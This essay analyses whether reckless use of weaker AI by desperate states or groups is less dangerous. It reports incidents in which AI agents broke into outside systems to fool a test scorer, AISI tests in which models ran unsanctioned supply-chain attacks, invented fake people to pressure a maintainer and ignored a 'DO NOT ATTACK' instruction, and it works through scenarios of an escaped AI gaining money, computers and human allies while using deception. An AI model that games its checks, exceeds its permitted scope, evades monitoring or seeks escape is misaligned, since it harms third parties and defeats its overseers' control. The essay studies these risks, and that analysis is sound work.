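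The agents divided up the work. One inherited the notes of an earlier agent, which had less budget left. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which passed parts of them on. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to the first agent's assignments. Agents posted "HOLD" or "VETO" to protect shared work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. They didn't always coordinate well. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

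OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve with the flaw they had been given. Within hours they had found a way to work out the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check their method too. The scorer did not check it, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that all this effort did not improve their scores.

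So the agents were trying to pass a test, not to survive or gain power, which makes the incident weak evidence for an AI with ambitions like those Shulman describes. But they did use other people's computers to pursue that goal. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 66 as interested in shared infrastructure or passwords. METR's staff had no time to check these labels carefully, and the model that produced them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself taken part in the attack.

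The agents showed little interest in dealing with people. One thought of emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it. METR found a few agents that considered alerting a human to what was going on, but none that tried. The agents helped each other freely. In a few cases they made explicit trades, with one agent offering to protect another's work in return for the same.

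At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped simultaneously. METR doesn't know why, but thinks some outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Agents then went on attacking OpenAI's own research systems and gained full control of one cluster. OpenAI investigated after a security alert on 19 July and connected the activity to the Hugging Face attack the next day. It has since locked away the research model's weights.

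These agents acted against their instructions for eleven days before OpenAI began to stop them. The company had missed earlier signs, including an agent that one of its teams saw using a message board in late May. METR has also documented dozens of lesser incidents across the major AI companies. But the models behind OpenAI's agents still ran on the company's computers, and ending the runs stopped the agents. To work for a rebel army, an AI system would need to run somewhere else.

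### Finding computers and money

The UK's AISI has tested the skills an AI would need to set itself up on other computers. Its April 2025 study, RepliBench, used 86 tasks of 20 kinds, which covered getting money and computers, copying model weights, installing them on new machines and keeping them running. With ten attempts per task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success on 15 of the 20 kinds. On the hardest versions, it did so for only 9. Models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running for long.

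In December 2025 AISI reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% in 2023 to about 60% for the best models in 2025. The tests used simplified settings, and the institute thought models were unlikely to manage the whole process in the real world. Newer models are much better at hacking, so these results probably understate what the best models can do now. Even so, an AI with an 80% chance of completing each of four independent stages would complete all four only 41% of the time, and one failure could expose it.

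RepliBench also warned that human help might close the remaining gaps. A partner in a war could provide that help by lending the AI a person who passes identity checks, a company that opens accounts and a building with a power supply. An escaped AI might therefore want a human partner long before it was in a position to ask for a robot factory.

Money would probably be a smaller problem. If the AI fits on one server like the one in the earlier siege example, which rents for about $270 a day, $1 million would cover ten years. Shulman pointed to North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts as a model for how an AI might raise funds and hire people, though he also said that stealing tens of billions of dollars would not build a nation-scale military. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR, found no decisive barrier to a large population of such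 AIs supporting themselves, partly because they could spread over many hidden groups of chips. The study assumed agents more capable than those available at the time.

The Hugging Face agents took over some outside machines, including a small environment that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. They used that environment as a base for the attack. Running a frontier model there would take far more computing power, and the customer would soon notice the bill.

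### What it could offer, and who would believe it

An escaped frontier model could break into networks, read intercepted messages and write software. If it ran on its own servers abroad, fighters could use it with just a phone. It could also do much of the slow work of fitting AI to an army's radios and records. It couldn't supply shells, drones or soldiers, so a side that had run out of those would still lose.

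Like stolen weights, an escaped model would probably lose its lead over freely available models within months, though an unreleased model would start with a longer lead. The AI would therefore have the most to offer soon after it escaped, when its developer would also be looking hardest for it. Shulman avoids this difficulty by imagining an AI that can invent new technology faster than everyone else, but nobody has demonstrated such a system.

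An anonymous offer of help would look like fraud or an enemy trap to a besieged government. The AI would have to prove that its help worked, but not that it was an AI, since a commander who hires a hacker online may never ask whether the hacker is human. Shulman suggested that it could start with help that brings immediate benefits the buyer can check. For example, it might send the location of an ammunition depot, which the army could shell and watch explode.

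But a true tip shows only that its source is well informed. In the Second World War, Juan Pujol, a double agent whom the British called Garbo, sent his German handlers a genuine warning of the Normandy landings, timed to arrive too late to be useful. Three days later he told them that the landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais, and they believed him. An enemy posing as a helpful AI, or a real AI, could likewise send accurate reports so that the client would trust a later false one.

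### Holding each other to the bargain

A client that cheats a patron risks losing future aid, and a patron that abandons a client alarms its other allies. An AI in hiding has no other allies to alarm, and no court would enforce the deal. Threatening to shut down the AI's server would give the client little control if the AI had copies elsewhere, even if the server were in the client's own cellar with a guard beside the power switch. Shulman thinks an AI might not care much about losing one copy, because developers constantly create and delete copies during training. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the American nuclear-weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, warns that a rogue AI might be impossible to deter or threaten.

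Exchanging small favours repeatedly could keep both sides honest for a while. Suppose each side gains 3 in a month when both keep the bargain. A side that cheats gains 5 that month, but cooperation then ends and each side gains 1 a month. If the relationship has a chance δ of lasting another month, keeping the bargain is worth 3/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the bargain is better when δ is above one half.

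A regime with a 90% chance of surviving each month would therefore keep its word. One with a 40% chance would take what it could and stop giving anything in return, so the most desperate clients would be poor partners. The AI could avoid this problem by making the exchanges smaller and more frequent. A 40% chance of surviving a month is about an 80% chance of surviving a week, so weekly exchanges would work even with this regime. Hacking and intelligence can be provided in weekly pieces, but the client has to build most of a data centre before the AI can use it, and once the AI has the data centre, it needs the client less.

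A losing leader might accept an AI's help even if he expected it to turn on him. Suppose he expects to fall in three months, and the AI would keep him in power for a year and then certainly betray him. He would gain nine months by accepting, while a secure leader who expected another twenty years in office would lose nineteen years. The losing leader has a reason to refuse only if the betrayal would be worse for him than the defeat.

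The leader's officers may see the AI's offer differently, because many of them could expect to survive a defeat and would have to live with whatever the AI did afterwards. They might shut down the server, tell the enemy about the AI or remove the leader. The AI would have to win over enough of them too, or help the leader watch them.

The AI might also get a better offer from its developer. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris propose that developers pay misaligned AIs to reveal themselves and cooperate. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, goes further and argues that the law should let advanced AI systems own property and make contracts, so that they gain more from trade than from conflict. A rich company in a country with working courts could pay far more than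 a rebel army and would be more likely to survive the next year. But the AI would have to believe the offer, and developers regularly deceive models to test them.

### Whom such an AI would choose

Desperate groups would appeal to an uncontrolled AI because they would accept worse terms and ask fewer questions, and outsiders can't easily frighten them with sanctions or air strikes they already face. There are also many of them. If each had a 10% chance of accepting the AI's offer, and the AI approached 20, there would be about an 88% chance that at least one would accept.

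But each approach also risks exposing the AI. If each had a one in twenty chance of being reported to a foreign intelligence service, 20 approaches would have about a 64% chance of exposing it. Desperate groups are also prone to leaks, because their members often have reasons to bargain with the enemy. An AI that could make only a few approaches would have reason to choose carefully which groups to contact.

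Strong states have the chips, factories and protection that the AI in Shulman's scenario would seek. An AI hosted by a nuclear power would be much safer from attack than one in a besieged capital with a single server and a few days of diesel. Shulman partly answers this by arguing that an AI could quickly make its allies too dangerous to attack. To do that, the AI would have to transform an army within weeks, and the fitting problems in Ukraine and the shortage of shells suggest that no present system could.

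A strong state needs the AI less, however. The United States and China have their own frontier developers, and experts who could examine the model, work out where it came from and perhaps copy it. Their governments would want to control the AI rather than bargain with it, so an AI trying to escape human control would gain little by handing itself to them. A strong government might also prefer to report the escape, since it has a lot to lose if the AI can't be controlled.

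The history behind Shulman's comparison partly supports the case for threatened partners. Hernán Cortés's most important allies came from Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded and cut off from salt and cotton. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards before joining them in 1519, so they had some idea of who their new allies were. They got privileges under Spanish rule that other peoples did not, but lost their independence. The comparison is limited because Tlaxcala had thousands of the soldiers Cortés needed, while most losing sides lack the chips and electricity an AI would need.

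Shulman's first example, North Korea, may therefore be the more likely partner. It is isolated and far behind in AI, but it has nuclear weapons, skilled hackers and long practice at evading sanctions, and it isn't about to collapse. A losing regime or an insurgency would better suit an AI that urgently needed a person to open an account, or a server and a place to hide for a few months, all of which a desperate group can provide. Once the AI had these, it would have no reason to stay loyal and could sell the same help to the other side. In the earlier example of two unequal armies, the smaller one lost faster when both got the same AI.

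## Whether reckless use of weaker AI is less dangerous

Most losing sides that get AI at all will get systems some months behind the best. Some people find this reassuring, because a careless user can do less damage with a weaker tool. Their argument, the discount argument, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system that slips out of human control can do harm on a large scale only if it can deceive the people watching it, spread to computers they don't run, and resist their attempts to correct it.
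2. The AI that desperate actors hold can't do these things.
3. So their carelessness adds little to the danger of losing control of AI.

The risk of such a disaster is the chance that an actor's AI is capable enough to cause one, multiplied by the chance that the actor would lose control of an AI that capable. Suppose a careful laboratory has a system that is certainly capable enough, and a 1% chance of losing control of it. Its risk is 1%. A losing regime is more careless and would have a 20% chance of losing control of such a system, but there is only a 1% chance that its downloaded model is capable enough. Its risk is 0.2%, a fifth of the laboratory's. If the chance that its model is capable enough rises to 10%, its risk becomes 2%, twice the laboratory's. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a reckless regime can pose as much risk as a careful laboratory while its AI is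 still much weaker.

Even the best models may not have reached the level that the first premise describes. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) notes that AI agents have already broken into other people's systems and out of their own test environments, as in the Hugging Face incident. Sourbut considers full escape and insider infiltration still hypothetical, though perhaps near. If he's right, the second premise is true of nearly everyone today, and the important question is how long it will stay true of careless actors.

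### Six months behind

Suppose the best models cross the danger level at month 0, and a careless actor uses open-weight models that trail them by six months, which is within the range of the estimates given earlier. The actor's models then cross it at month 6. People who accept the discount argument say that the actor's recklessness matters little even then, because either a frontier model has already done something terrible, or laboratories and governments have had six months to study such systems and prepare.

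But the laboratories might get through those months safely because they were careful, and without a disaster to alarm them, others might not prepare. The careless actor would then be the first to run such a model without precautions, in a world no better defended than before.

If good defences take *D* months to build and the gap is *L* months, the careless actor has a dangerous model in a poorly defended world for *D* − *L* months. With a six-month gap, that period lasts a year if the defences take 18 months, and there is no such period if they take four. The gap could also shrink, for example if the leading laboratories stopped to fix a safety problem while the developers of open-weight models continued.

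Some defenders learn quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute says it discovered misbehaviour in its own tests on 28 July 2026 and had announced results from a new test for the same behaviour by 28 September. Other defences are slower. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, and to take old systems offline if they can't patch or monitor them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he acknowledged none of this advice was new. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

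Fixes to closed models also don't reach the careless actor. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that updates to an open-weight model help only if other developers adopt them. Six months of preparation would therefore have to go mostly into protecting whatever such a model might attack.

### Unsanctioned attacks in the British tests

The misbehaviour in July is among the best evidence that a model's ability affects how dangerous it is. The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the models access to the open internet, as a human attacker would have, and switched off their developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond its task and targeted real people or organisations.

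UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took them in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (about 3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs.

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

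These numbers are small enough that models with a true incident rate of 3% would get through 44 runs without an incident about a quarter of the time (0.97⁴⁴ ≈ 0.26). In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But agents misbehaved in other runs even though they had what they needed to solve it properly.

The institute then studied the behaviour in simulation, where it could do no harm. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated every computer and person the tested model contacted. The researchers measured how often the tested model tried a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software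 they trust, on a project outside the challenge.

GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which faced fewer of the scenarios, in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Clear instructions made attacks much less frequent. On the ten scenarios where GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, it attacked in 26 of 50 runs, but in only 4 of 49 when the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope.

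In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) extended the test to eight models and read each model's reasoning to see why it usually stopped short of an attack.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
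| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Part of this fits the discount argument well. The rate rose with each of the three OpenAI models, and from Opus 4.8 to the more capable Mythos 5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 seem to have held back largely because they couldn't find a way to proceed.

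Ability can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 almost never attacked. Better training may be the reason, but these models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested, so they may behave worse outside tests. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, which may have made it attack more freely. In OpenAI's own tests, unlike in the British ones, Astra on the whole broke security and safety rules less readily than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

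### What the tests say about weaker models

All eight models in the later test were closed, so it provides no direct evidence about models that a desperate actor could download. The October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag in cyber ability implies that the best open-weight model was roughly level with GPT-5.5, which never attempted an attack. If the lag stays the same, open-weight models will match GPT-6 Astra's ability in the spring of 2027, but these results cannot show whether they will behave the same way.

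GPT-5.5's score of zero is also only partly reassuring, because a weaker model that fails to start an attack may still continue one that somebody else has started. In a separate experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues put models in the position that Mythos 5 had reached in July, just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real. GPT-5.5 often continued the attack or prepared to, even in versions where it said, when asked directly, that this would harm a real person.

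When given all 16 pieces of information, Mythos 5 continued in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. This is a failure of correction, which is one of the abilities in the first premise, but the model was probably trying to finish its task rather than escape control.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) covers more of the relevant models. It compares 13 open and closed models on three sets of conditions for losing control, including misaligned motives and the ability to evade monitoring. The models differed most in evading monitoring, where the strongest stood out for being able to counter it rather than for noticing it. That supports the discount argument, since a weaker model might have the motive to evade its users without the skill. But the situation could change quickly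 if the next downloadable model had the skill as well.

### How war might make control harder

Kempkey and colleagues give the fullest account of how smaller wars could lead to a loss of control. They call this hypothesis the most speculative of their three and a priority for further work, and they give no numbers because the precision would be false. They describe three ways smaller wars could have this effect.

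War could pressure people to deploy a system early. If making AI safe takes time or reduces performance, a losing army has a reason to skip the work. But Kempkey and colleagues accept that the delay and loss of performance may turn out to be very small, and they aren't sure that these wars would add more pressure than ordinary competition between AI developers.

War could also lead people to give AI wider permissions. A state that has lost many of its officials and officers might let AI do their jobs in intelligence, administration or command. A misaligned system would then learn more about its situation, have more power to act, and need fewer approvals, so people would take longer to notice anything wrong. Kempkey and colleagues think this is most plausible in fragile states after years of fighting. The effect could be small or even reversed if people keep the power to override the system,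 or if AI improves record-keeping and reduces corruption.

War could also make a failure harder to detect and stop. Outsiders may not know what is happening in a conflict zone or whether an AI caused it, and they may have no safe or lawful way to reach the computers. But satellite images and public sources could make conflict zones easier to observe, so Kempkey and colleagues think the difficulty of intervening may be the larger concern.

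In the British experiments, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. Such reasoning could make attacks harder to detect. In a similar incident at Anthropic, after-the-fact monitoring would probably have missed the attack because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable. An exhausted officer checking an AI's explanations in wartime would probably miss such an attack too.

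Most of this concerns *r*, the chance of losing control of an able system, and doesn't show that a desperate actor's system is able, which is *k*. Kempkey and colleagues say that all three pathways depend on access to highly capable AI, so someone could accept their whole argument and still discount the risk heavily today. The disagreement is partly about definitions. They count AI as out of control if it acts with substantial autonomy on aims that its operators can't reliably predict, constrain or override, and a system could do that without spreading beyond one ministry.

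### Twenty actors, one model

Small risks add up if enough actors take them. If 20 desperate actors each have an independent 2% chance of causing a serious loss of control, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

The result depends heavily on the illustrative 2% risk per actor. At 0.1% each, the chance of at least one disaster among the 20 actors is only about 2%. The actors' risks may also be less independent than the formula assumes, because many of them would download the same model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this model is capable enough and, if it is, each actor has a 20% chance of losing control of it. Each actor's risk is still 2%, but the chance of at least one disaster falls to 0.10 × (1 − 0.8²⁰) ≈ 10%. If the model is capable enough, however, about four of the 20 actors would lose control of it, and outsiders would have to deal with several disasters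 at once.

So the objection weakens the discount, but by less than one would expect from the 33%. The objection gets stronger over time, because each new release might be capable enough, and the participants in a long war can try several.

### Weaker safety training

A downloaded model might be less safe than a closed model of the same ability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. If a model stays within its task because of its training, removing that training could make a weaker model more dangerous than a stronger one.

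One reply is that a model without refusals only does more of what its user wants. It becomes a better weapon but gains no aims of its own, so the problem is misuse rather than loss of control. Training also can't add or remove much raw ability, so a model that couldn't spread before still can't.

The reply is mostly right about models far below the danger level, but the table gives a reason to doubt it for models closer to that level. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 usually refrained from attacking because it was outside the task or harmful, and fine-tuning that removes refusals might also weaken that restraint. The British experiments did not test this. Some open models may also have worse motives than their users expect. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* found that versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that reason before answering scored 18% to 33% higher on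 misaligned motives than versions that don't.

### Wide permissions in place of ability

Many of the simulated attacks ended because the model couldn't open an online account. A desperate user could remove that obstacle by giving an agent accounts, money and passwords, or by connecting it directly to drones. If an officer logged a model into a command network, it wouldn't need the ability to break in. GPT-5.5 would continue an attack that it hadn't started, which suggests that this kind of help matters.

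But a regime can give an AI agent access only to what the regime controls. An agent with the army's passwords could fire on the wrong village or black out the capital, which would be a disaster for the people there. It would still need abilities of its own to spread to computers abroad or survive after its users cut the power. Giving a weaker AI wide permissions therefore increases the danger inside the country much more than the danger to the rest of the world, unless the regime has something like long-range missiles or chemical weapons to put under the AI's control.

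### Harm without a takeover

An AI system could start a larger war by mistake, without deceiving anyone. In January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American troops in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. A less accurate recognition program would make more mistakes of this kind. Kempkey and colleagues also warn that several AI systems can escalate a conflict by reacting to one another, even if none of them is misaligned.

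Cyber tools can also spread out of control without much intelligence. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, according to an American government estimate. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The malware used no AI model, and its makers only had to care more about hurting Ukraine than about who else it hit.

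Reckless use of weaker AI may be less dangerous because people could isolate and rebuild infected machines, which might not work against a stronger AI that planned for those measures. Weaker models are also worse at getting into well-protected networks, as the British Zero Energy test showed. But Haigh thinks the test network may have been more secure than many real ones, so a weaker model would still find plenty of targets.

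This objection refutes the broad claim that weaker AI is always less dangerous in reckless hands, but it doesn't refute the discount argument's narrower claim about losing control of an AI system that spreads and resists correction. If the main fear is a mistaken attack that draws in a nuclear power, a careless regime may be more dangerous with an inaccurate system than with an accurate one.

### When the discount is large

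Reckless use of weaker AI is least likely to lead to an AI takeover when the AI is far from being able to attempt one and the war will end soon. A regime with six months left can't do much to bring about a takeover if the models it can download are a year short of that ability. Most desperate actors in late 2026 are probably in this position, and the harm they do with AI that works as intended is a more pressing concern.

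Reckless use of weaker AI is only slightly less dangerous if open-weight models approach the danger level, defences take much longer to build than those models take to catch up, and many wars last for years. With the earlier figures, a regime 20 times as careless as a laboratory was the greater risk if its model had more than a 5% chance of being capable enough to be dangerous. The regime could therefore be the greater risk even if its model probably wasn't that capable.

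Any reduction in danger from using weaker AI doesn't apply to an actor who has a frontier system. A coup faction might use the state's own, a regime might use false accounts to access one, and an escaped AI might offer to help either of them. If the actor's system is as capable as the laboratory's, and the actor is 20 times as likely to lose control of it, the actor is 20 times as dangerous as the laboratory.
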